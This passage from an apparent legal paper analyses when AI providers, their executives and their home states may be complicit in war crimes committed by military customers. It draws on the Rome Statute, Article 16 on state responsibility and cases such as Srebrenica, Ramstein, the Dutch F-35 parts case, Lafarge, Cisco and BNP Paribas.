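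The proposal therefore fails for most developers as a reading of the Rome Statute. It is more promising in national courts that accept dolus eventualis for complicity, and in cases where a developer knows that a particular unit deliberately skips its checks. As a suggestion for new legislation, it would deserve a separate debate about whether the threat of prison would make engineers test their systems more carefully or only drive careful engineers out of the field.

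### How knowledge builds up over a contract

A provider's state of mind can change while its contract stays the same. In the invented example below, a company supplies a summarising model to an air force whose northern command is deliberately bombing clinics. The model helps prepare the strikes throughout. The last column gives the highest standard the chief executive would meet for strikes after each date.

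| Date | Event | Standard met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The company signs a one-year contract. The air force has a good record. | None |
| 10 April | A newspaper reports that the northern command has hit three clinics full of patients. Nobody at the company is following the war. | Negligence, if a careful supplier would have been |
| 20 May | An employee sends the chief executive the article. She thinks it may well be true and does nothing. | Recklessness, or dolus eventualis if she accepts the deaths |
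| 8 July | Officers tell reporters that their commander chose the clinics on purpose and that his staff used the model. She now thinks more such attacks are likely. | Awareness of a probable crime |
| 15 August | The integrator offers her the usage records. She refuses them, telling a colleague that she would rather not know. | Wilful blindness |
| 3 October | A UN inquiry publishes the commander's orders and target files that his staff made with the model. She believes the findings, and the attacks go on. | Knowledge |
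| 1 February 2028 | She renews the contract on the same terms. | Knowledge |
| 1 March | The commander asks for a tool that finds clinics faster. She wants his attacks to succeed and has it built. | Purpose |

Under the ad hoc tribunals' standard, she could be guilty of aiding the strikes that followed the July reports. The Dutch rule might apply to her in May, if she had accepted a considerable chance that the attacks would continue. An American court applying *Global-Tech* could treat her as knowing from August. Article 25(3)(d)(ii) would probably apply from October, when she knew what the commander and his staff intended.

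It is harder to say when she would become liable under Article 25(3)(c). On the *Bemba* reading, a prosecutor could cite the February 2028 renewal as evidence that she meant to facilitate the strikes, since she chose to keep helping after learning what they were. On the strictest reading, she would not be liable until March.

A helper must have the required state of mind when she gives the help, so what she learns in October does not make her guilty of helping with the April strikes. But that knowledge matters even before the renewal, because the model assists with new strikes between October and February, and she could have suspended it on any day in that period.

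The official finding in this example is so damaging because it names the unit, shows a continuing policy and connects the model to that policy. She would learn much less from a finding that one strike was probably a war crime, with no evidence about the model. If she read a finding and honestly thought it was wrong, she would not have knowledge. A court would want to hear her reasons, and would be less likely to believe her if her only reasons were the air force's denials.

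## When one state answers for helping another

States help one another fight wars in many of the ways that AI companies help armies. They pass on satellite images, relay data, supply parts and lend bases, while the recipient decides what to attack. The law on such help binds only states, but decisions under it have dealt with shared information and communications links, which resemble what a language model provides more than pesticide does.

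The central rule is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, published with an official commentary. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them. But in the 2007 Bosnia genocide case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, held that Article 16 reflects customary law, which binds all states.

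### The elements of Article 16

A state is responsible under Article 16 if it aids or assists another state in committing an internationally wrongful act and meets two further conditions:

- it gives the help "with knowledge of the circumstances" of the wrongful act;
- the act would also be wrongful if the helping state committed it.

The second condition keeps a state from being held to treaties it never joined. The United States is not a party to the treaty banning cluster munitions. If it helped a member of that treaty to drop cluster bombs on a tank column, the member would be in breach, but the United States would not be responsible under Article 16. The condition makes little difference to attacks on civilians, because the ban on such attacks binds every state.

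Almost any kind of help can qualify. The commentary mentions Libya's 1986 complaint that Britain had let American aircraft take off from British bases to bomb Tripoli. Information can qualify too. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Restraint Becomes Complicity* (2026), by the lawyer Tjorben Studt, discusses reports that Russia gave Iran satellite images to help it find American targets. If Iran used them only to hit military objectives in self-defence, there would be no wrongful act for Russia to assist. Russia might be responsible if it knew that Iran was using the images for unlawful retaliation.

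Studt is harder on Britain, which reportedly let the United States use its bases only for defensive action against missile sites that Iran had used to strike countries in the region. He regards the whole American and Israeli campaign as a war of aggression, so he thinks a purely defensive strike can't be separated from it. This seems too quick, because Studt himself considers Iran's attacks on civilian infrastructure in the Gulf states unlawful, and those states could ask an ally to help stop the launches.

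His argument does show that a state can be responsible for assisting an unlawful war even if every missile hits a military target, whereas the Rome Statute's limits on the crime of aggression protect the executives of a company that supplies the war.

### A significant contribution

Article 16 itself sets no minimum amount of help. During the drafting, a United Nations paper raised the possibility of specifying how material the help must be, and said the commentary should address the matter in any event. According to the final commentary, the help need not have been essential to the wrongful act; it is enough that it "contributed significantly to that act" and was clearly linked to it.

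A later passage in the commentary is mainly about compensation, though it seems to point the other way because it allows that the help may have been "only an incidental factor". The helping state answers only for its own assistance, so it does not have to pay for all the damage if the strike would clearly have happened anyway.

The commentary's test is close to the "substantial effect" that criminal courts require of an accomplice. Suppose a government lends an ally a computing centre, and the ally uses it to run the software that produces the target files for attacks on working clinics. The government's contribution is probably significant, even if the ally could have rented computers elsewhere. A general loan to the ally's treasury would be much harder to link to those attacks.

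### Knowledge in the text, intent in the commentary

The text of Article 16 requires knowledge. The commentary adds that the state must have given its help "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act, and that the relevant officials must have intended this. Suppose a government lets an ally use its radar station to protect convoys, then learns that the ally also uses the radar to guide attacks on clinics. The government regrets the attacks but keeps the station open for the sake of the alliance. It has the knowledge that the text requires, but lawyers disagree about whether it has the intent that the commentary requires.

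Helmut Aust, in *Complicity and the Law of State Responsibility* (2011), defends the intent requirement. He argues that states cooperate constantly and might stop giving aid if they had to answer for every misuse of it. The commentary reflects the same concern when it notes that a state giving aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will misuse it.

Miles Jackson, in *Complicity in International Law* (2015), argues that knowledge should be enough. The draft text that states commented on uses the word "knowledge", and a purpose requirement would excuse a helper that was certain of the harm but indifferent to it. A government's purpose is also hard to prove, because ministers and officials may support the same transfer for different reasons.

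In *Aiding and Assisting* (2016) and a later article, Harriet Moynihan of the think tank Chatham House proposed a way to reconcile the text with the commentary. In her view, a state intends to facilitate a wrong if it knows, or is virtually certain, that the recipient will use the help for that wrong, whatever the assisting state hopes to gain. The government with the radar station would therefore be responsible once it learned about the clinics. A state that only ought to have known would not be responsible, though wilful blindness could take the place of knowledge.

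Moynihan's reading is the most convincing of the three. It gives "intent" a meaning that criminal lawyers already use, and it allows ordinary cooperation, since a general suspicion about an ally is not near-certainty. In practice it usually gives the same result as Jackson's.

### Serbia and the Srebrenica genocide

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Bosniak men and boys from Srebrenica. Bosnia argued before the ICJ, among other things, that Serbia had been complicit in this genocide. The judges applied the Genocide Convention's own rule on complicity, which they thought did not differ significantly from Article 16.

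The judges had little doubt that the killers drew on the substantial military, financial and political support Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb army. But they held that an accomplice must at least know that the perpetrators intend to destroy the group. The army's leaders had decided to kill the men only shortly before the killings began, and Bosnia had not proved conclusively that Serbia was still supplying the army while clearly aware of the plan. The judges therefore rejected the complicity claim. They did not settle the dispute over whether an accomplice must also share the intent to destroy the group.

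Serbia nevertheless lost on its separate duty to prevent genocide. That duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. How much the state must do depends on its capacity to influence the perpetrators, and Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state did. It could not defend itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed. When the judges refused to award financial compensation, however, they did take into account that those efforts might have failed.

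The judges also held that complicity always requires a positive act of help, whereas a state can breach the duty to prevent by doing nothing.

### Two duties that may go further than Article 16

Common Article 1, the first article of all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. It clearly requires a state to control its own forces, but lawyers disagree about whether the state must also try to make other states comply.

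In its 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention, the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that states must not assist violations and must do what they reasonably can to prevent them. On this view, a state should refuse to transfer weapons if facts or past patterns lead it to expect that the recipient will use them for violations, whether or not it intends to facilitate the violations. The US State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, rejected this broad interpretation the same year, saying that the United States promotes compliance by its partners as a matter of policy.

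The ICJ has leaned towards the broader view. In 1986 it held that the United States must not encourage the Nicaraguan rebels it supported to violate the Conventions, and in 2004 it said that all parties had a duty to ensure that Israel complied. Opinio Juris' *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (2025) mentions a more recent case, which Nicaragua brought against Germany over its support for Israel. In April 2024 the ICJ declined to order emergency measures against Germany but reminded all states of their duties when they transfer arms to warring parties. These decisions do not make clear how much effort the duty requires. The prohibition on assisting violations is much more firmly established than a general duty to prevent them.

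Article 41 of the Commission's articles applies to serious breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules that states cannot set aside by agreement, such as the bans on aggression and genocide. Other states must not recognise as lawful a situation created by such a breach, or give aid or assistance in maintaining it. Unlike Article 16, this rule does not mention knowledge because, according to the commentary, a state could hardly fail to notice such a breach.

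The ICJ described similar duties in its July 2024 advisory opinion on Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory. It found that presence unlawful and held that all states must not help maintain it. According to Studt's summary of the opinion, states must also avoid economic dealings concerning the territory that could entrench Israel's presence there. An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment does, and the court did not expressly base its conclusion on Article 41.

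This rule is about lasting situations, so it fits surveillance of an occupied population better than a single strike like Minab. The Guardian reported in 2025 that an Israeli unit kept recordings of Palestinians' calls on Azure, and that many of them were on servers in the Netherlands. If the recordings helped Israel maintain its presence in the occupied territory, one could ask whether the Dutch government had to act once it knew of them. Merely having the servers on its soil would probably not count as giving aid.

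### American flight data for Peru and Colombia

In the early 1990s the United States gave Peru and Colombia radar tracking data to help them intercept aircraft carrying drugs. Both countries then adopted policies of shooting down suspected smugglers who refused to land. The Pentagon suspended the data sharing in May 1994, and officials asked the Justice Department whether the sharing could lawfully resume.

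The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered in an opinion of 14 July 1994, written by Walter Dellinger. The opinion relied on American criminal law, not Article 16. A federal statute makes it a crime to destroy a foreign civil aircraft in service, and the office concluded that the statute covered foreign governments' personnel as well as terrorists. American officials who supplied the data could therefore be aiding and abetting a crime. The office advised them not to share information or give other help if there was a "reasonably foreseeable possibility" that it would be used in a shootdown.

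The contribution was easy to establish, because a fighter pilot has to find an aircraft before he can shoot it down. American officials' knowledge decided the matter. Peru and Colombia had made their policies known, so the officials could not claim to think the two countries wanted the data only for arrests. "Reasonably foreseeable" is a lower standard than a court would normally apply at a trial, but the office was advising officials on how to avoid committing a crime. A provider deciding whether to supply an army is in a similar position.

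Congress changed the law that autumn. It exempted shootdowns from the criminal ban if the president determined that drug trafficking posed an extraordinary threat to the other country's security, and that the country had procedures to identify and warn aircraft before firing. The United States then resumed sharing data. In April 2001 a CIA surveillance plane pointed out a small aircraft to the Peruvian air force, which shot it down. It was carrying American missionaries, and the attack killed one of them, Veronica Bowers, and her baby daughter. The CIA's inspector general later found that in earlier shootdowns crews had repeatedly skipped the safeguards that made the help lawful.

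### Drone signals through Ramstein

American crews in the United States have flown drones over Yemen using signals relayed through a satellite station at Ramstein, a US air base in Germany. In 2012 a strike in the village of Khashamer killed two members of the bin Ali Jaber family. Their relatives sued the German government, arguing that it had to protect the right to life by stopping unlawful use of the base.

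The German courts disagreed about which issue decided the case. GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021) describes how the Higher Administrative Court in Münster partly sided with the family in March 2019. The court found factual indications that some past strikes had been unlawful, and ordered the government to take appropriate measures to ensure that drone attacks using Ramstein complied with international law. The Federal Administrative Court reversed this ruling in 2020. One of its reasons concerned Germany's contribution to the strikes. It held that merely relaying signals, with nobody in Germany deciding whom to attack, was too weak a link to the German state.

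The Federal Constitutional Court also ruled against the family on 15 July 2025. Jones (2025), in *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case*, reports its conclusion that Germany had not violated international law by failing to monitor or prevent the strikes strictly. But the judges accepted that Germany could have a duty to protect foreigners abroad. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026) gives the two conditions:

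- a sufficient link to the German state;
- a serious risk of systematic violations of humanitarian law or of human rights law that protects life.

The judges found no such risk in the family's case. They therefore left open whether Germany had any responsibility for the drone operations, according to osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge*. The final ruling depended on the risk of violations, not on how much the relay contributed. The judges also gave the government wide discretion in assessing its ally's conduct, including the ally's view of whom it may lawfully target.

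The requirement of systematic violations is strict. A single badly checked target would not meet it, but a practice of approving targets without time for proper review might. Studt argues that the result would probably be different if Ramstein relayed signals for strikes on Iran, because those strikes would be part of an unlawful war.

However, families may rarely get a court to apply the two conditions. In a later case, Abdalrahman J., a Palestinian whose wife and infant daughter were killed in Israeli attacks, challenged German export licences for tank transmissions. The Constitutional Court dismissed his complaint because he had no standing to challenge an export licence, and treated existing rules on arms exports as sufficient protection. *Discretion Without Limits*, by Lilian Löwenbrück and Alina Pucko, objects that rules protect nobody unless someone applies them. Both work for the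 human rights organisation that supported his complaint, but the objection is a good one.

### Dutch parts for Israel's F-35s

The Netherlands supplies parts for F-35 fighter jets to several countries under a permanent licence from 2016. After the war in Gaza began, the responsible minister reviewed the licence and let deliveries to Israel continue. Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued.

On 12 February 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal ordered the Dutch government to stop delivering F-35 parts to Israel. According to JURIST's *Netherlands appeals court orders stop to the export of fighter jet parts* (2024), the judges found a clear risk that Israel might use the jets to commit serious violations, because it did not take enough account of how its attacks would affect civilians. The claimants did not have to connect a particular part with a particular bomb. WorldECR's *Dutch Supreme Court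 orders government to reassess ban on F-35 parts* (2025) reports that the government's lawyers argued a ban would be pointless because the United States would deliver the parts anyway. Whether Israel could get the parts elsewhere might matter to a claim for compensation, but the licensing test concerns only what Israel would do with them.

The Dutch Supreme Court (2025) overturned the order on 3 October, but only because the appeal judges had assessed the risk themselves instead of leaving that to the minister. The court gave the minister six weeks to review the licence again under the Arms Trade Treaty and the European Union's rules on arms exports, which bar further deliveries if there is a clear risk that the recipient will use the goods for serious violations. The Dutch government acknowledged in a letter that month that the review could not consider broader foreign-policy interests.

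A ceasefire began in Gaza a week after the ruling. In *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), a letter of 14 November, the Dutch government told parliament that one month was too short to judge whether the ceasefire would last, so Israel would stay excluded from the licence. PAX's *Crucial victory* presents this as an admission that a clear risk remained, but the letter does not go that far. According to *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026*, the government reviewed the licence again in mid-May 2026, kept the exclusion and promised another review within six months.

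In this case too, the court based its decision on the risk of future violations, and the amount of help hardly mattered. However, the ban does not cover parts that Dutch companies send to other countries in the F-35 programme, and those parts can still end up in Israeli jets. An AI provider that refuses to sell directly to an army faces a similar problem, because the army may still get its AI through integrators and resellers.

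### When a company's conduct becomes the state's

Article 16 covers only help from one state to another, so Anthropic cannot be responsible under it for helping the United States. Nor does it cover a state's own acts. If US forces unlawfully attacked the school at Minab, the United States is responsible for the attack itself rather than for assisting it.

Under Article 5 of the Commission's articles, however, a company's conduct counts as its government's when the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority and the company acts in that capacity. The commentary gives the example of private security firms that governments hire as prison guards. An AI company would qualify if the law authorised its staff to approve targets, but selling software does not give it that power.

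Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The ICJ has interpreted control strictly. In 1986 it held that the United States was not responsible for all the acts of the Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, trained and equipped, because it had not had effective control of the operations in which they committed the alleged violations. The court confirmed that test in the Bosnia case. A provider that trains its model before a sale and decides for itself how to train it is not acting for the state. Its engineers might be acting for the state if they adjusted a target ranking on an officer's orders during an operation (E).

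In that case the state would be responsible for the engineers' work as its own. This would not clear the engineers or their employer, because the articles do not determine the responsibility of individuals or companies. Companies' own duties come from other rules.

### The home state's responsibility

A provider's home state can be responsible under Article 16 when the provider sells to a foreign military. Suppose a government licenses the export of a model for ranking targets, knowing that a foreign air force uses it to attack clinics. The licence is a positive act of help by the state, even though a private company delivers the model. The case would be stronger if the government had also paid for the model or negotiated the sale.

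Many AI services cross borders without such a licence. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. If a foreign army opens an ordinary account (B), the home state may have done nothing that counts as assistance. An accuser would then have to rely on a duty to prevent violations, such as the one under the broad reading of common Article 1, and show that the government knew of the use and could have stopped it. The accuser's case is harder still with published weights (A), because the state cannot recall them.

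### What carries over to companies

The licensing test suits AI supply better than criminal law in one respect, which is that it applies before anything is supplied. A licensing authority considers the recipient's record and what the goods can do, while a criminal court judges a particular attack after it has happened. A provider can ask the licensing authority's questions before it signs a contract. It would need to know which units will use the model, for which tasks, and how those units have dealt with earlier civilian deaths. It could answer most of these questions without knowing whether Claude put the school at Minab on a target list.

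The duty to stop also carries over, and a provider running a continuing service can act on new facts more easily than a government that has already delivered aircraft parts. The provider does not have to cancel everything. According to a letter the Dutch government (2024) sent to parliament, the Hague Court of Appeal accepted that the government could in principle license parts again, with a condition attached, if a wider regional war broke out. A provider could similarly keep translating for an army's medical service while refusing to rank the army's targets. Given what happened in Peru, it should also want a way to check that the army keeps to the condition.

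Under the Dutch Supreme Court's ruling, the state has no obligation to review an old licence, but it must apply the treaty criteria if it chooses to do so (Verfassungsblog, 2025). This would be a poor model for companies, because a government that never reviews an old licence may be better off than one that does. Companies should instead schedule reviews in advance, as the Dutch government has since done, and hold an extra one after a serious incident.

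The parts of the law that rest on the equality of sovereign states do not carry over to companies. States have no general authority to judge one another, which is one reason German judges gave their government so much room in assessing American drone strikes. The condition that the act would also be wrongful for the helper has a similar basis, and it makes little sense for a company, which is not a party to the Geneva Conventions. A provider questioning an army's assurances has no diplomatic relationship to protect, but its interest in keeping the contract is a reason to examine its judgment more closely.

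## Which rules and courts can reach a company

A company can meet every condition for complicity and never be held responsible in court, because someone must also have the right to sue or prosecute and a court must have the power to hear the case. In June 2026 the American network-equipment maker Cisco won in the US Supreme Court against people who accuse it of helping the Chinese government to find and torture them. The judges decided that the plaintiffs could not bring a claim for aiding torture under the two statutes they had relied on, although Cisco did not dispute before the court that international law recognises such liability.

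### The International Criminal Court

Article 25 of the Rome Statute gives the International Criminal Court jurisdiction over "natural persons", meaning human beings. A prosecutor could therefore charge a provider's chief executive or one of its engineers, but not the provider itself. When states negotiated the statute in 1998, France proposed adding companies, but the delegates could not agree, partly because many national legal systems had no concept of corporate crime.

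Unless the UN Security Council refers a situation to it, the court can act only if the crime took place on the territory of a state that accepts its jurisdiction or the accused is a citizen of one. The United States and Iran are not members, so the court could not try an American executive over Minab unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction, which Iran could do retroactively. It could try a British engineer at the same company, because Britain is a member. Palestine joined in 2015, so the court can try accomplices of any nationality for crimes in Gaza.

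### Trials in Paris and Stockholm

French criminal law applies to companies as well as people. Arab News' *French cement maker Lafarge found guilty of financing jihadists in Syria* (2026) reports that a Paris court convicted the cement maker Lafarge and eight former employees of financing terrorism on 13 April 2026. The court found that Lafarge had paid armed groups, including Islamic State, nearly €5.6 million in 2013 and 2014 to keep a plant in northern Syria running. According to Global Cement's *Lafarge to appeal conviction for financing terrorist groups in Syria*, the court fined the company €1.13 million, the maximum for the offence, and added a customs fine of €4.57 million for breaching sanctions. It sentenced former chief executive Bruno Lafont to six years in prison. The company and all eight co-defendants had appealed by late April, according to Business & Human Rights Resource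 Centre's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026).

Financing terrorism is easier to prove than complicity in a killing, because the prosecution does not have to link the money to a particular attack. But a financing charge also limits what victims can get from the case. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *An unprecedented verdict* explains that the judges refused compensation to Lafarge's former Syrian employees because they considered that individuals cannot be victims of terrorism financing.

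A separate investigation of Lafarge for complicity in crimes against humanity was still open after the verdict, according to *War and business*, an article on the legal news site Justice Info. France's highest court let that charge go ahead in 2021, holding that knowingly paying millions to an organisation with an exclusively criminal purpose can be complicity, even if the payer only wanted to stay in business. An AI provider that supplied a group like Islamic State could expect the same reasoning to apply. The reasoning does not transfer easily to supplying a national army, which also has lawful purposes.

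The Swedish case concerns Lundin Oil, which explored for oil in what is now South Sudan during Sudan's civil war. Prosecutors accuse its former chairman, Ian Lundin, and its former chief executive, Alex Schneiter, of complicity in grave war crimes between 1999 and 2003. ThePrint reports that the company allegedly helped by asking the Sudanese government to secure a potential oilfield, knowing that this would mean seizing the area by force. The army and an allied militia then allegedly bombed and killed civilians and burned villages. Both men deny the charges.

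The trial opened in September 2023, after more than a decade of investigation, and became the longest in Swedish history, with prosecutors seeking ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter (Arab News' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs* (2026)). Swedish courts cannot convict companies of crimes, but they can fine them and confiscate their gains. The claim against the company, now called Orrön Energy, is 2.4 billion kronor, according to The Index Post's *The South Sudan Blood Oil Trial in Sweden Nears Its Judgment* (2026). Hearings ended on 28 May 2026, and the Stockholm District Court has since moved its judgment from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027 (Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026)).

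A conviction would have limited relevance to AI providers, because Lundin Oil allegedly asked an army to do something for the company's own benefit, whereas a provider sells an army a tool for the army's purposes. The ruling on jurisdiction may matter more to them. Schneiter is Swiss and does not live in Sweden, but in 2022 Sweden's Supreme Court allowed his trial there because the case had enough of a connection to the country. A Swedish court might also hear a case against executives of an American provider with a Swedish branch.

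### Cisco and China's Golden Shield

The case against Cisco is the closest American courts have come to judging a technology company for tailored help with state violence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarises the allegations in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). They are unproven, because the courts were deciding only whether the case could go ahead.

In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party began a violent campaign against Falun Gong, a spiritual movement. The Party wanted a nationwide system, the Golden Shield, to track Falun Gong members online, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build one. Cisco allegedly competed hard for the work, promised in its Chinese marketing to tailor the system to the campaign, and won contracts from 2001. Engineers in California designed software that identified individual members from patterns of internet activity.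 They continued to support and expand the system, and Cisco later added video surveillance with facial recognition. Officials allegedly used the information to find members, and used details about their families to force them to renounce their beliefs under torture.

The victims sued in 2011, and a trial judge dismissed the case in 2014. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it. Its test for aiding and abetting under international law was close to the one in *Furundžija*, requiring a substantial effect and knowledge but not purpose. The judges thought the complaint met this test because Cisco had allegedly given essential technical help while aware that torture and arbitrary detention were substantially likely. On that reasoning, a provider whose engineers tune a targeting workflow (E) for an army it knows is attacking civilians would face a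 serious risk of liability.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 23 June 2026 without deciding whether the Ninth Circuit had the right test. The main claim relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a law of 1789 that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". The statute gives courts jurisdiction but does not say who may sue for what. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) the Court had left judges a narrow power to recognise new kinds of claim. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, now held that judges have no such power, for two reasons:

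- these cases by their nature touch on foreign policy, which belongs to the president and Congress;
- creating a right to sue is a job for Congress, which had already provided a narrower remedy in the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991.

She did not disturb claims for piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors, three offences that were familiar in the eighteenth century. Victims cannot sue under the statute for torture itself, so they cannot sue anyone for aiding it.

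One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the 1991 act, which makes liable a person who "subjects" someone to torture. Eight justices agreed that "subjects" does not cover aiding and abetting. An executive who ordered torture might still be liable.

Sotomayor, joined on the Alien Tort Statute by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. The law firm Debevoise's *Supreme Court Narrows Liability Under the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) also interprets the decision as an overruling. Sotomayor argued that judges should consider foreign-policy risks case by case, and that this case carried little risk because Congress and several administrations had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong. She also cited a study that found only 300 suits under the statute by 2022, of which 52 succeeded.

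Her answer on foreign policy is persuasive in Cisco's case, but it would have done little to help people bombed by the United States or an ally, because they could seldom show that the American government had condemned the attacks. Even if the dissent had prevailed, suits over Minab or Gaza would have struggled on the foreign policy question.

The Court had also agreed to consider whether a helper must act with purpose or whether knowledge is enough, according to the questions listed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. The majority did not decide that question, so the decision does not support the claim that Cisco's alleged conduct was not complicity.

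### What American law still allows

Federal prosecutors can still charge a company under the War Crimes Act together with the general federal law on aiding and abetting. But only the Justice Department can bring such a case, and for an American strike it would have to accuse its own government's forces of a war crime. Prosecutors brought the first charges under the act in December 2023, when they accused four Russian-affiliated soldiers of torturing an American in Ukraine. Prosecution is a more realistic risk for a provider that sells to a hostile foreign army.

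Victims can also sue for negligence or wrongful death under the ordinary tort law of a state such as California. These claims do not require anyone to have committed a war crime, so they suit a model's own mistakes much better than criminal law does. If a model's summary left out a report that a building was a school, and the building was then struck, a negligence claim against the provider would not depend on the commander's guilt. The victims' family would still have to show that the provider owed a duty of care to strangers abroad, that the omission led to the strike, and that a careful developer would have prevented the omission.

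American judges sometimes apply foreign law to such a claim. In October 2025 a New York jury found the French bank BNP Paribas liable under Swiss law for banking transactions between 1997 and 2011 that helped Sudan's government commit human rights violations. A judge had ruled earlier that Swiss law governed the claims. ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin that supports the plaintiffs, says the jury awarded three refugees almost $21 million in a class action for more than 20,000 people. *Kashef v. BNP Paribas*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Hausfeld, describes a 2021 ruling that the refugees had alleged enough to show that the bank "knew or should have known" what it was financing. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than the knowledge criminal courts require.

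A federal appeals court may still overturn the verdict. The trial judge refused to set it aside in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Loses Bid to Throw Out $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026), and the bank appealed. It argues that the judge misread Swiss law and excluded evidence that Swiss and European law allowed the transactions. The Swiss and American governments filed briefs supporting the bank, according to BNP Paribas' *Sudan Litigation* (2025). The appeal was still pending on 30 August, when BNP Paribas (2026) said it would soon file its reply.

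American judges do not have to accept a foreign government's account of its own law, but Switzerland's support strengthens the bank's appeal. The financial industry has a broader worry, which an AI company selling ordinary accounts (B) would share. SIFMA's *Kashef v. BNP Paribas* (2026) frames the issue as whether a firm can be liable for a government's crimes because it provided "ordinary banking services". If the verdict stands, having provided a standard service on standard terms will be a weaker defence in such civil cases than it was for the platforms in *Taamneh*.

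### When the customer is the American military

A suit over American operations faces further defences. Under the political question doctrine, courts refuse to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. Caterpillar relied on this doctrine when sued by Palestinian families and the family of Rachel Corrie, an American activist who died under an Israeli military bulldozer in Gaza in 2003. The United States had paid for the bulldozers as military aid. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case in 2007 because it could not hold Caterpillar liable "without implicitly questioning, and even condemning" American policy towards Israel (The New York Sun, *Caterpillar Escapes Liability For Israeli Bulldozer Operations*). The court never decided whether Caterpillar had aided war crimes, as the plaintiffs' lawyers point out in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Corrie et al.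 v. Caterpillar*.

The argument is even stronger when the Pentagon buys the model and uses it in its own war, and weaker when a foreign army pays for a cloud account from its own budget. Opinio Juris' *Corporate Conduct Protected by Political Question Doctrine* (2007) noted at the time that the ruling left open what happens when the link to the US government is less obvious.

Military contractors have also argued that they share the government's own protection from lawsuits. The leading case, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outward. The manufacturer has a defence against a claim over the design if three conditions hold:

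1. the government approved precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the manufacturer warned the government of dangers in them.

Some appeals courts went further and barred nearly every suit over a contractor's part in combat. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026). Fluor ran services at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where a Taliban operative employed by its subcontractor built a suicide bomb with tools from work. He killed five people and severely injured Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The Army investigated and blamed Fluor's lax supervision. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that Hencely could sue for negligence under South Carolina law, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. The government's interest in combat blocks a claim only if the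 disputed conduct is really the military's own. The case then went back to the lower courts, so Fluor has not yet been found liable.

The details of the contract therefore matter for AI supply. If the Pentagon buys a standard model (C) under a contract that does not mention omissions from summaries, a claim over a dangerous omission would probably survive, since Thomas repeated *Boyle*'s point that a "stock model" generally gets no protection. If the Pentagon instead orders the provider to remove a warning about old data, and the provider explains the danger before complying, the provider would have a good defence because the government made the decision. The defence can therefore protect tailored help more than standard supply, although criminal law treats tailored help as more serious. But a claim that officers spent too little time on a target would challenge the military's decision, and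 *Hencely* offers little support for such a claim.

Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that a trial could expose sensitive documents and force commanders to justify wartime decisions to a jury. Congress could restore the wider protection by statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains.

Secrecy may be the hardest barrier. The government can refuse to produce evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and judges may dismiss a case that cannot safely go ahead without that evidence. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men accused Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, of planning the CIA flights that took them to be tortured. The government intervened, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the suit by six votes to five. Jeppesen was accused of supplying a service to a secret operation, as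 an AI provider could be. A family suing over Minab would need the target file and the model's logs, the records the Pentagon would be most likely to withhold.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The nonbinding UN Guiding Principles, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out a responsibility for companies to respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not a court could compel them to. They distinguish three levels of involvement in harm, and what a company is expected to do depends on the level.

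- Cause: the company's own conduct produces the harm. It should stop, and help to put the harm right.
- Contribute: the company helps or encourages someone else to do harm. It should end its contribution, use its influence to reduce whatever harm remains, and take part in the remedy.
- Directly linked: a business partner does harm connected with the company's products or services, but the company did not contribute. It should use its influence over the partner, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider leaving if that fails. It need not provide the remedy itself.

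The UN human rights office's 2012 guide to the principles gives an example of contribution that resembles AI supply, in which a company gives user data to a government that uses it to trace and prosecute dissidents.

Under the principles, companies should also respect humanitarian law in armed conflict. A lawful strike on a naval barracks would therefore not normally count as a harm that the provider must prevent. But a harm can count without being a crime. If US forces failed to take feasible precautions at Minab, the children's deaths would count even if everyone in the chain of command honestly believed the school was a barracks.

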